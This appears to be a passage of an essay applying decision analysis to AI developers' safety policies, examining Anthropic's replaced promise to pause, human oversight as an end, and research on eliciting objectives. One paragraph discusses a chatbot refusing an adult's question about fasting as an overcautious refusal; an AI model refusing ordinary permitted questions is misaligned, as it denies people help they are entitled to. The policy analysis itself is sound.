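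Two of Keeney's criteria for an end are in tension. An end should be *essential*, meaning that the available options affect it, and *controllable*, meaning that the decision covers every way the decision-maker can influence it. Broad objectives tend not to be controllable. Your quality of life is essential when you decide what to have for dinner, but it isn't controllable, because most ways to improve it have nothing to do with dinner.

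"The long-term benefit of humanity" is too broad an end for a safety policy, because a developer also affects it through its prices, lobbying and choice of research projects, which the policy doesn't cover. "Fewer jailbreaks", meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, is too narrow, because nobody would mind a jailbreak that never led to harm. Between them are "fewer deaths from our models" and the slightly broader "fewer deaths from anyone's AI models". The dispute about Anthropic's promise to pause centres on the choice between these two.

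Keeney sometimes deliberately stops short of the final end. In the mid-1990s, American Express wanted a better way to decide which prospective customers to pursue. Its existing model considered only expected profit, and the company had been losing market share for more than ten years. Keeney and the company's executives settled on four ends: short-term profit, short-term cash flow, and the company's shares of the charge card and credit card markets. Market share was a means to later profit, but Keeney kept it as an end. To avoid counting the same profit twice, Keeney defined short-term profit as the earnings from card use over the next three years under existing arrangements, and used market share to represent all profit beyond that.

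An AI developer could treat remote disasters in the same way. Nobody can say how many lives keeping people in charge of AI research today would save in 2040. The developer could still include "people in charge of AI research" in its list of objectives to stand for those distant effects, as long as the entry for deaths covered only nearer-term deaths.

### Checking the list

Once the ends are separate, the developer still has to check whether they make a good list. Keeney's book gives nine criteria for this, including the two above, and his chapter *Developing Objectives and Attributes* (2007) also gives criteria. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, compared the criteria in several textbooks, one of which Keeney co-wrote, and found them much the same. A good list is complete, concise, non-redundant, understandable and measurable.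 Its objectives should also be independent, so that how much of one objective people would give up for another doesn't depend on how a third turns out.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published definitions would fail some of these checks. OpenAI's is incomplete if its staff care about human control, and "catastrophic risk" is hard to understand when Anthropic uses it at two different scales.

Choosing how to measure an objective can involve a moral choice that is easy to miss. The summary of Keeney's book compares two ways to measure loss of life. If a planner counts deaths, saving a ten-year-old counts the same as saving an eighty-year-old. If the planner counts expected years of life lost, saving the child counts eleven times as much, because the child would lose 66 years and the older person 6. A developer that promises "fewer deaths" has to pick one of these measures, or another, before it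 can compare a pathogen that mostly kills old people with one that kills people of all ages equally.

It is hard to make a list of objectives both complete and concise. Marttunen and colleagues found several reasons why lists grow too long in environmental planning. Specialists want to include every indicator they know, and interest groups propose objectives that favour the option they already prefer. Splitting an objective into parts can also distort the result, because people may then give it more total weight even if the parts add no new information. A safety policy with four lines on weapons and one on manipulation might therefore lead its users to give weapons more weight, even if no one had decided that weapons mattered more.

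One remedy, from a textbook by Keeney and Howard Raiffa, is to test whether leaving out the objective could change the best choice. Marttunen and colleagues think few analysts use this test, presumably because it is hard to do in one's head. They suggest instead judging separately how important the objective is in general and how much the available options differ on it. Preventing nuclear war is enormously important, but that objective can't help a developer choose among three release plans that would affect it equally.

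### What double counting does to a decision

Suppose a developer compares two policies by scoring each from 0 to 1 on preventing harm and on delivering benefits. The numbers here are invented. Policy A scores 0.7 on harm prevention and 0.6 on benefits, and Policy B, which is more cautious, scores 0.8 and 0.4. The developer weights harm prevention at 0.6 and benefits at 0.4.

*A: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.66*

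*B: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64*

Policy A wins narrowly. Then somebody suggests that a safety policy should get credit for its safeguards, and adds "number of safeguards" as a third objective with a weight of 0.2. The other two weights shrink in proportion, to 0.48 and 0.32. Policy A has a moderate number of safeguards and scores 0.5 on the new objective, while Policy B has many and scores 0.9.

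*A: 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.32 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.628*

*B: 0.48 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.692*

Policy B now wins comfortably, though neither policy has changed. The developer wanted safeguards because they prevent harm, and the harm scores already included their effect. Any weight above about 0.05, not just 0.2, would have reversed the result.

Without double counting, B would win only if harm prevention deserved more than two-thirds of the weight. By adding the third line, the developer raised the combined weight of harm prevention and its means from 0.6 to 0.68, just past that point, without anyone arguing for the change. The new line also makes B's advantage look larger than it is. B scores 0.1 higher on preventing harm but 0.4 higher on having safeguards, which suggests that many of its extra safeguards achieve little.

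A developer that doubts its harm scores can adjust them instead of keeping the third line. If it thinks its analysts underestimate how much a second filter helps when the first one fails, it should raise B's score for harm prevention and explain why. A cautious developer might reasonably prefer the third line because it can count safeguards, whereas its harm scores are guesses, but a separate line gives credit to every safeguard, including the useless ones.

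Analysts can sometimes spot double counting in the scores. Marttunen and colleagues suggest checking whether two objectives rise and fall together across all the options. For example, the phosphorus flowing into a lake rises and falls with the overgrowth of algae it causes. A strong correlation may mean that one objective is a means to the other, but it may also mean that the two overlap or have a common cause, so someone still has to ask the "why?" question. The check also needs a good number of options, so it is more useful for the thirteen wastewater plans in one of the team's case studies than for a developer choosing between releasing a model and delaying it.

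### Anthropic's promise to pause

For more than two years from September 2023, the best-known promise in any safety policy was Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards couldn't keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) makes clear that the promise covered training models as well as releasing them.

Version 1.0 had a narrow exception. According to GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment but widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the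 world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did lower its requirements, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

Version 2.2, in effect from May 2025, contained both the promise and the wider exception. It also covered what Anthropic would do if a model needed stronger safeguards than it had. Anthropic would first try temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the model's weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any new model that was at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to rarely need the stronger restrictions.

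Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) removed the general promise. The company now promises to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. First, if it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make this argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

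None of these promises covers the case in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic had this case in mind when it rewrote the policy, though it said the situation had not yet arisen. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if others were lax, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will raise if others are strict or if it is well ahead.

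The starting point matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and will have to use its judgement. Its old promise to pause stayed in force when evidence about competitors was lacking, but under version 3.0 Anthropic promises nothing in that case, because both delays require clear or strong evidence.

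### Would a lone pause save lives?

Anthropic defends its focus on the total risk from all developers by arguing that the world could end up less safe if one company stopped alone while the others carried on without strong safeguards. The least careful companies would then set the pace of development, and the company that had stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

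Whether this is right depends on how much a careful company restrains its rivals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four developers each create a 1% chance of catastrophe this year, or roughly 4% in total. If one of them stops, the total falls to 3%. The pause makes the world more dangerous only if it makes each of the other three more than a third riskier. That is a large effect for one company's absence, but it is possible if the company had been doing most of the industry's safety research.

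If the company that pauses had a risk of 0.4%, much lower than its rivals', an increase of about 13% in each rival's risk would cancel out the gain from pausing. But the old promise applied only when Anthropic couldn't make its own model acceptably safe, so it would be odd to assume that its model was the safe one, unless the rivals' models were even less safe.

The length of the pause matters too. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and a leading developer seems unlikely to lose its influence over such a short stop. Anthropic was worried about much longer pauses. In explaining the change, it cited a RAND report that called its own highest security level, meant to stop the world's most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. A company that had promised to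 wait for that level of security could be waiting for years.

People who objected to the change worried instead about who decides and when. By the time a model fails its safety review, the company has already paid to train it, and a competitor may be a few weeks from releasing something similar. The arguments for going ahead will look more convincing than they did two years earlier. Unlike case-by-case judgement, a promise made in advance takes some of the decision away from people under that pressure. This is a good reason to prefer a binding rule even if it will sometimes give the wrong answer.

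GovAI argues that a pause would also have been a credible sign to outsiders that Anthropic took the danger seriously, because companies don't give up revenue lightly, and that it might have pushed others to act. Under the new policy, Anthropic could state in a Risk Report that the risk was unacceptably high and release the model anyway, and GovAI doesn't expect that to cause the same reaction.

But the old promise was never very binding. Anthropic could rewrite the policy at any time, and eventually did, and the wider exception would probably have covered most situations in which a pause had serious drawbacks. GovAI reports that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because the company let them believe that this one was firm. The promise may also have distorted the company's judgement about its models. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers huge costs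 or a halt, the staff who decide have a reason to find that it hasn't.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because the second would have tempted the company to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. They still expect the change to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and they fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. The loss of the promise troubled them less than it did some others, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

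GovAI's preference for honesty is sensible, but it doesn't answer the critics' point about pressure. If a company can't bind itself, a law could require every developer to pause under the same conditions, which would remove both the temptation to continue and the disadvantage of stopping alone. GovAI says Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for strong regulation.

### Did the end change, or only the means?

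We can apply the "why?" test to the old promise to pause. Pausing mattered because it would keep a dangerous model out of use, which mattered because it would prevent deaths. On this reading, the promise was a means of preventing deaths, and Anthropic was free to replace it once it stopped serving that end.

The promise was also meant to serve other ends. Anthropic says it hoped the original policy would make the company treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, encourage competitors to adopt similar policies, and turn capability thresholds into moments when companies and governments could agree that a danger was real. It also hoped governments would be ready to help by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one company.

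Anthropic says the first two of these worked fairly well. The policy led Anthropic to build better filters for dangerous biological content, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. The third mostly failed because the tests were too ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

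A company has good reason to look for new means when two of the four links between its policy and its goals have failed. Anthropic's replacements include the Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it hopes will maintain the internal pressure that the old policy created. These can do some of what the promise was meant to do, but a list of goals that the company itself calls non-binding can't keep an unsafe model out of use.

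The change went further, though, because Anthropic also moved from the risk of its own models to the total risk, like the EPA moving from emissions to the concentration in the air. The new objective is closer to what people ultimately care about, so in Keeney's terms it is a step up the chain. It is also less controllable, because most of the ways to lower the total risk belong to other companies and governments. A developer that adopts the broader objective without gaining new options can do little to achieve it, and has a ready explanation if it falls short.

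Anthropic also replaced its limit on risk with a comparison of risks and benefits. It had weighed benefits when it designed the earlier safeguards, but now it can weigh them again for each decision. A limit and a trade-off are different answers to the question of how many deaths are worth risking for something else, not means of preventing deaths. A company can switch from one to the other without changing its list of ends.

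Some critics would say that the end itself changed, because they never saw it as reducing the total harm done by everyone. Many people think the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to prevent killings by others. Philosophers call such a duty *agent-relative* because it gives each person a different aim, in this case that *he or she* not kill. A doctor with this duty may not poison one patient to stop a colleague from poisoning two. If the old promise expressed such a duty, it was close to an end in its own right, and Anthropic can't justify replacing it by pointing out that a competitor would have done the same harm anyway.

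The old text only partly fits this reading. Anthropic promised not to impose unacceptable risks itself, which sounds agent-relative. But it also said it might relax its safeguards if its own contribution to the danger was small, which makes sense only if the total danger is what counts. The company didn't have to choose between the two ideas until they seemed likely to conflict. If it had stated its ends separately from its safeguards in 2023, readers might have seen the conflict three years earlier.

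### When something is both

Human oversight of AI systems is clearly a means, because people who can correct a system can stop its mistakes from killing anyone. It may also be an end. One test is to compare two AI systems that run a hospital pharmacy and make mistakes at the same rate, when people can overrule only one of them. Someone with no preference between the two values oversight only as a means, while someone who would choose the system that people can overrule, even if it gave one more wrong dose in a million, values oversight partly for its own sake.

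Keeney's criterion of independence is another check. According to the summary of Keeney's book, when people's trade-offs between two objectives depend on a third, it is usually because a means has been listed among the ends or an end is missing. If you would give up a lot for oversight of an unreliable system but nothing for oversight of a perfect one, you probably want oversight because it prevents mistakes. If the amount you would give up falls as systems improve but never reaches zero, oversight is both a means and an end for you.

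An objective that is both a means and an end can go on the list of ends without double counting if it is defined carefully. Keeney describes an agency that wants to help the bears in a remote area. Their habitat is a means to having more bears, so counting both would normally be a mistake. But the habitat is also home to smaller animals, birds and plants, so the agency can keep it on the list if the habitat score covers only those other species and the benefit to bears is counted under bears. Similarly, a developer could count the deaths that oversight prevents under harm, and list oversight separately only for the value of people running their own affairs. This would take discipline, because most people who think about oversight are thinking about the deaths.

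A Swiss project to plan a wastewater system, one of the cases that Marttunen and colleagues analysed, shows how easily ends and means get mixed up. Its 19 objectives included fewer infections from sewage and a greater say for citizens in decisions about the pipes. The planners justified the greater say partly by its effect on social acceptance, which makes it a means, though many people would count it as an end. The list also included good management, which the planners measured with a score for organisational quality. It's hard to see why residents would care about that score unless it led to fewer burst pipes or lower bills.

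One way to tell whether transparency is an end or a means is to ask whether anything could replace it. In version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic said that it might remove parts of a Risk Report for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from the public. If it removed a lot from a report on one of its most capable models, outside experts would review a nearly complete version. If transparency is only a means of catching mistakes, a good reviewer can replace the public and may do the job better. But review is not a substitute if people are entitled to know what risks a company is imposing on them, because informing a reviewer doesn't inform the public. A developer that accepts this entitlement can still withhold a recipe for a pathogen, but it should recognise that something is lost when it does.

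Personal autonomy, the freedom to run one's own life, is also both a means and an end. Suppose an adult asks a chatbot about the dangers of fasting for ten days. A full answer may lead to a better outcome, since she knows her body and circumstances better than a company does. But even if she would be slightly safer without the answer, a refusal treats her as someone who can't be trusted with her own decisions. Under a policy whose only end was fewer deaths, that refusal would be a success. Whether autonomy is an end rarely matters for questions about nerve gas, where other people's lives are at stake, but it matters a good deal if a developer extends its safety policy to smaller harms.

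### Revising ends

The American philosopher John Dewey doubted that people can settle their ends first and then look for means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he used Charles Lamb's comic tale about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners touch the scorched meat, lick their fingers and enjoy the taste. From then on, whenever they want roast pork, they build a house, put pigs in it and burn it down. Dewey argued that this is absurd only when the means are considered along with the end. People learn what an aim is worth by finding out what achieving it requires and what else it brings about, and they revise the aim as well as the method. He called the aims that guide action "ends-in-view", and thought of them more as working plans than as fixed goals.

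Keeney could reply that the pork-eaters forgot to list somewhere to live among the things they wanted. He also accepts some of Dewey's point. In his article for MIT Sloan Management Review, he says that it's useful to go back and forth between values and options, although the principle should be "values first". They differ mostly in emphasis, but the difference affects how to read a revised safety policy. Keeney treats a change of ends as a sign that somebody missed something the first time, whereas Dewey treats it as a normal result of learning.

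If ends are always open to revision, a company can revise any end that gets in its way. Anthropic seems to have noticed this danger with its Roadmap, whose goals it says it will try not to make less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This rule would be just as useful for the policy as a whole. It allows a company to drop a goal after learning that it doesn't help anyone, but not after learning that it is expensive. Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise to pause were of both kinds.

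Henry Richardson, a philosopher at Georgetown University, offers a way to tell good revisions from convenient ones. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), he argued that people can reason about ends as well as means, contrary to the old idea that reason can only find means to ends we already have. They do this mainly by making their ends more specific and checking whether the result fits with everything else they care about. A couple who want "a good education" for their daughter may decide, after arguing about it, that they want her to think for herself. They have worked out what they meant by a good education rather than found a means to it, and either of them could give reasons for the answer. Richardson also thought people could do this without putting all their ends on a single scale.

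When an end is made more specific, rather than replaced, whatever satisfies the new version should also satisfy the original. To her parents, a daughter who thinks for herself has had a good education, but one who gets into a famous university may not have. Anthropic's change fails this test. Under version 3.0, the company could release a model that posed an unacceptable risk on the grounds that competitors' models were just as dangerous, and the release would break the original commitment. The revision may still be right, but Anthropic has replaced one aim with another and needs a reason to prefer the new one. Its argument about competitors explains why the total risk matters, but not why the company's own share should no longer be limited.

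## How are objectives drawn out of decision-makers and experts?

The "why?" test can sort a list of objectives, but it can't add one that nobody has thought of. To get the list, decision analysts use elicitation, a structured procedure in which they interview decision-makers and experts about what they value. In experiments, people who tried to list their own objectives left out about half of them.

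### The interview

According to the summary of his book, Keeney gives interviewers several prompts. One is a wish list, in which people describe what they would want if nothing constrained them. When they run out of ideas, the interviewer can ask about especially good or bad options, what is wrong with the present arrangements, which consequences would determine the decision, or what others with a stake in it would want.

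At an AI developer, the interviewer might start with "What would you want from this policy if money and deadlines were no obstacle?" Later questions could be "Which release, by any company, would you least like to have approved?" and "What would the person who runs a hospital's computers want from us?" Asking about constraints also helps. Someone who says that testing can't continue past March probably has a reason, such as a contract or a rival's launch date. That reason is also an objective and should go on the list, where people can weigh it openly against the others.

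Decision-makers and experts contribute different things. A virologist can explain how a model's answer might lead to an outbreak, which helps link means to ends, but she has no special authority on how many deaths averted would justify delaying a vaccine.

Keeney advises asking each person separately, because people in a group tend to anchor on the first ideas they hear, and in a company the first speaker may also be the boss. The interviewer then rewrites each remark as an objective with a direction, merges duplicates and draws the network of objectives.

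Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, describe a case at Seagate Technology, a disc-drive maker that had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to turn them into one company with common objectives. Keeney began working with the new company in 1995 and interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each. He first let them talk about their hopes and plans, then raised topics they had barely covered, such as customers, shareholders, society, and what they personally wanted from the job. Each executive later received a written list of their objectives and a draft network to correct.

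The combined list had 39 specific objectives in eight categories. Each executive had mentioned between eight and 23 of them, with an average of 14, or 36%. When Keeney presented the full list, the executives agreed that it represented what the company wanted to achieve. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if each had reviewed the list alone, since in a group a sales manager may accept an engineering objective without thinking of it as his own.

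The paper records which objectives each person mentioned, so one can work out how quickly the list would have grown with more interviews. A single interview gives 14 objectives on average, three give about 28, six give about 35 and nine give about 38. By the twelfth interview, almost no objectives are left to find, and interviewers often stop when people no longer say anything new.

That rule works only if the people interviewed differ enough. Keeney's prompts covered society, but only one of the 12 executives gave a specific objective for it (to be a good corporate citizen), while nine gave specific objectives for employee satisfaction. This may fairly reflect the business of a company that sells storage software. But if an AI developer interviewed only its own executives, they could run out of new ideas after nine interviews and still have hardly mentioned anyone outside the company.

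### How much people leave out

Bond and colleagues also ran three experiments with business students. In the first, students imagined choosing a business school and wrote down every objective relevant to the choice. Then they saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and matched the ticked items to what they had written. Any ticked item without a match was an objective they had missed.

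The second experiment repeated this with students on an executive course. The third involved students who were choosing a summer internship at the time. They had a week to think, could consult other people, and received a reminder from the researchers halfway through.

| Decision | People | Objectives ticked | Already on own list | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
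| Business school (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The missing objectives were often important. In the first experiment, 10% of the students left out the objective they later ranked first, and 71% missed at least one of their top five. Those students ranked their objectives straight after the matching, so they may have favoured the ones they remembered writing. The executive students ranked theirs about a week later, when they were less likely to remember, and the figures were higher, at 35% and 79%. In the internship experiment, students rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had thought of.

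Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the students' omissions, since those with shorter lists didn't tend to miss more objectives. The internship students also weren't just ticking every box to look thorough. They gave a rating of only 2.9 to a decoy, "allows me to mentor other employees", which none of them had mentioned and which wasn't on the master list.

This result needs careful interpretation because the researchers did not distinguish means from ends. The internship list included making good contacts, improving one's résumé and becoming more attractive to employers. A student who listed the third but forgot the first two had mostly missed ways to get what she wanted. So people who leave out half of their objectives haven't necessarily left out half of their ends. An AI developer that forgets to list faster responses to security alerts has a gap in its plans, but it will compare those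 plans by the wrong standard if it forgets human control over the future.

Bond and colleagues also had no direct evidence that people with incomplete lists make worse decisions. They probably do, at least sometimes. For instance, a company that doesn't think of manipulation as a harm won't test for it, so it will have no results that could reveal a problem.

### Which prompts help

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for the cause of these gaps and a remedy. They first had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster and then explain why they had missed some. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49% said, roughly, that they had thought too narrowly, and 36% that they hadn't thought hard enough.

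The evidence for narrow thinking comes mostly from what the students said about themselves. The researchers also sorted the business school objectives from their earlier data into four categories and ranked these, for each student, by how many objectives the student had come up with. The fullest category held 2.60 objectives on average and the emptiest 0.58, compared with the 1.84 and 1.36 they would expect if categories made no difference. This gap seemed to support narrow thinking, but ranking the categories by their counts produces a similar gap even in random data. If six objectives were drawn at random from 14 that were spread as evenly as possible over four categories, the fullest category would hold about 2.5 on average and the emptiest about 0.6.

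The experiments with prompts are more useful. In one, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. The researchers then gave them headings, such as personal objectives after graduating, and asked for more. The students added an average of 4.5 and rated these almost as important as the originals. Even so, they later ticked 22 objectives on a master list, about nine of which they had not listed either time.

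The headings could have helped, or just the second attempt, so the next experiment gave people only one attempt. Of 158 new business students, some got a blank page, some got headings, and some got four examples. Students with headings listed more objectives than those with a blank page (12.7 instead of 9.2), but both groups missed an average of 7.9 objectives that they later ticked. Students with examples missed more, 10.8 on average. This fits the finding in memory research that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. An AI developer that opens a workshop by showing last year's capability thresholds may therefore make it harder for its staff to think of anything else.

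In the last experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.39 objectives for an internship and then received one of six requests to list more. Five of the requests began with a warning that people usually list less than half of their important objectives on the first attempt.

| Request | Average number added | Share who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list (no warning) | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
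| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Warning people that they had probably missed some objectives made by far the biggest difference. Most of those who were warned found more, while most of those who only reviewed their lists decided they were finished. People given a higher target listed more objectives, though the students asked for nine fell well short. On average, they rated the objectives they added as highly as their first ones.

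These figures count everything the students wrote, and the experiment with headings showed that a list can get longer without becoming more complete. Someone who needs nine more objectives can split "good pay" into salary, bonus and expenses. The ratings rule out trivial padding but not this kind of splitting, so an interviewer would have to check the additions for overlap.

Bond and colleagues recommend that each person first list objectives alone, then try to double the list, and only then look at headings or somebody else's list. Group discussion comes last, with people taking turns to offer one objective at a time. An agency that combines the lists of several interest groups should show each group where its objectives appear in the combined list. The full list can be long because it has several uses. In the researchers' example, 19 of 30 objectives help people think of new options, while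 only five are needed for the final comparison.

AI developers have no established master list of objectives, but a language model could draft one in seconds. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* reports on a study in which researchers rated model-generated lists on nine criteria from Keeney's work. The individual objectives were often sensible, but the lists were incomplete and repetitive, and included means even when the instructions ruled them out. Keeney reviewed two of the lists and thought that both were better than most people could produce, but that neither was fit for a careful comparison of options. *Our Approach to Learning*, from the Kogod School of Business, reports that the lists improved markedly when people guided the model step by step and then criticised and revised its work.

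Newer models may be better at separating means from ends, but the experiments suggest using a model's list of objectives after people have written their own, as a check. An AI developer that used its own model would be wise to get a second list from another source, since the company's training shapes what the model treats as important.

### From computer security to AI

The closest published applications concern computer security, where companies also have long lists of safeguards but a less clear idea of what the safeguards are for. Dhillon and Torkzadeh (2001), in *Value-Focused Assessment of Information System Security in Organizations*, interviewed 73 managers in the south-western United States, in industries including banking, hotels, health care and pharmaceuticals. The interviews lasted about 40 minutes, and the prepared questions included what the managers' objectives would be without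 any constraints, what they would change about the current situation, and how they could tell that security was failing.

The interviews produced 411 wishes, problems and concerns. The researchers rewrote these as objectives, so that "security is an issue of confidentiality" became "emphasize importance of confidentiality". They sorted the resulting 93 objectives into nine groups of fundamental objectives and 16 groups of means objectives. A later, larger study, *Value-focused assessment of information system security in organizations* (Dhillon and Torkzadeh, 2006), used interviews with 103 managers to identify 86 objectives, also in nine fundamental and 16 means groups. A panel of seven security experts validated the results.

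In the 2001 study, the managers raised many concerns that a technical checklist would miss. The means included trust between employer and staff, a fair distribution of work, and an understanding of employees' financial difficulties, as well as familiar measures such as passwords. This is a good reason to interview people outside the security team. An AI developer might hear from its staff that tired reviewers approve things they shouldn't, a problem that no capability threshold would reveal.

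The list of fundamental objectives is less convincing. It includes security awareness, good staff management, and training for managers. Awareness looks like a means, since it matters mainly for preventing employee mistakes that expose data. Privacy is one of the few items that people would plausibly want for its own sake.

The researchers' framing probably caused this. They took maximising security as the overall objective and counted an objective as fundamental if it was an essential reason for managing security well, so nobody had to say what the security was for. If an interviewer asks an AI developer's staff "How can we improve our safety policy?", they will probably talk about tests and filters. Asking "What should never happen because of our models, and to whom?" is more likely to get them to talk about ends. Interviewing some of the people whose data a company holds would also help,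 because the managers could speak for them only indirectly.

A later study, *Organizational objectives for information security governance*, applied the same method to how organisations govern their security as a whole. It proposes six fundamental objectives and 17 means objectives.

Little has been published on using this method for AI. In 2022, a group of information systems researchers proposed interviewing lawyers, judges and policymakers about the legal and ethical values at stake in AI. They planned to continue until nobody raised anything new, and then to build a network of means and ends with the "why?" test. They don't appear to have published any results, and no AI developer seems to have published an account of using such interviews to set the objectives of its safety policy. A developer may have done so privately, but for now we can only guess that the method would work as well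 there as it did at Seagate. Testing this would take little effort, since Keeney's first round took only about 12 hours of executives' time.

### Do people have values to report?

Some psychologists doubt what this section has assumed so far, that people have a full list of objectives in mind and only need help recalling it. They think people often have no settled view about an unfamiliar question and construct one on the spot from whatever the question suggests.

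The best-known evidence that people's stated preferences depend on how they are asked comes from experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in the early 1970s. They offered people pairs of bets with similar expected winnings, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the likely win, but many of them put a higher price on the long shot when asked to name a price for each bet. This makes it hard to say which bet they really preferred.

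A safety committee's answers could easily depend on how an interviewer phrases the question. Suppose a release would earn $50 million but carries a one-in-10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people. If asked whether to approve it, the members may think about the deaths and refuse. If asked how much revenue they would give up to avoid the risk, they may think about money and say $10 million, which implies that they should approve the release. An interviewer who asked only one of these questions would report a clear preference that the committee doesn't have.

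In *Value Elicitation* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of views about whether people already know what they value. At one end, people already have an answer to any clear question. At the other, they have only a few basic values and must work out what these imply about everything else. The first view is plausible for familiar questions, such as what to have for dinner. The second seems closer to the truth for AI developers, because hardly anyone has had to decide how much medical research would have to speed up to justify a slightly higher risk of a pandemic.

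If people work out their values during the interview, the choice of prompts will affect the result. In a dissertation on technology design, Bednar had participants draw up a plan for a technology and then consider it from the perspective of three ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much good they do, prompted many ideas about a wide range of values. Virtue ethics brought in character traits, and deontology, the ethics of duty, drew attention to social values. Together, the three considerably extended the set of values in the original plan. This supports using several perspectives, but it also means that an interviewer who used only one would have collected a different list.

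The experiments on missing objectives can be read as evidence that people recall objectives they already hold or that they construct them from more general knowledge, and Bond and colleagues accept that either may happen. People who heard a higher target produced more objectives, which suggests that they were making some of them up as they went along. But students who got a blank page, headings or examples ticked similar numbers of objectives on the master list, around 18. So the first prompt changed what came to students' minds without noticeably changing how many objectives they recognised as their own.

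Lists of objectives may also be steadier than the trade-offs between them. A committee member who gives inconsistent answers about the $50 million release still cares about both deaths and revenue, but the amount of revenue they would give up to prevent a death changes. Keeney thinks it is meaningless to say that casualties are five times as important as costs, because this doesn't specify how many casualties or how much cost. A meaningful statement would be that preventing one casualty is worth $5 million. An interviewer should therefore be fairly confident in a list, less confident in the trade-offs, and least confident in a general rating of importance, including the ratings in these experiments.

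Decision analysts have mostly accepted the objection. In *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that if people construct their values during an interview, the interviewer should openly help them do it well by breaking a hard question into parts, explaining the consequences, and letting people compare their answers and resolve conflicts between them. They compared the interviewer's job to an architect's rather than an archaeologist's. Lichtenstein and Slovic had run the experiments with bets, so they were familiar with the problem.

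To apply this to the safety committee, the developer would ask the members both questions and then show them that their answers conflict. They might decide that the $10 million figure was careless or that their refusal was a reflex, and either conclusion would be better grounded than their first answers. The developer could repeat the exercise a month later with different wording and treat any answers that changed as unsettled.

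An interviewer who helps people form their values, rather than uncover values they already hold, has a lot of influence over the result. Someone looking for existing values can report finding none, but someone helping to form them will always produce some, and the people interviewed may not notice how much of the result was the interviewer's idea. If an AI developer hires someone to help its executives form their values, outsiders would want to know who that person was and what questions they asked. The company could easily publish the questions.

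### Answers that suit the company

People may also know what they want but prefer not to say it. An executive who holds shares in an AI developer has a personal reason to want an early release, but may say the aim is to get useful tools to patients.

Heymans and Heyman (2024), in *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance*, reviewed research on the motives of people who shape AI guidelines and policies. They distinguish the interests people declare from those they hide, and think researchers have neglected both. The dangers they discuss include "ethics washing", where an organisation pays lip service to principles it doesn't put into practice, and "ethics shopping", where it adopts only the principles that suit it. Companies also have a motive to argue for self-regulation, since they benefit from rules that nobody can enforce.

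Heymans and Heyman point out that people who allege political motives behind AI guidelines have lacked a robust way to show those motives. Critics have mostly had to argue from the guidelines themselves. The review gives good reasons to expect strategic answers from an AI developer's staff, but it doesn't measure how common such answers are, and it concerns public documents rather than private interviews. An employee may be more candid with an interviewer than in a press release, or may hold back for fear that the notes will come out in a lawsuit.

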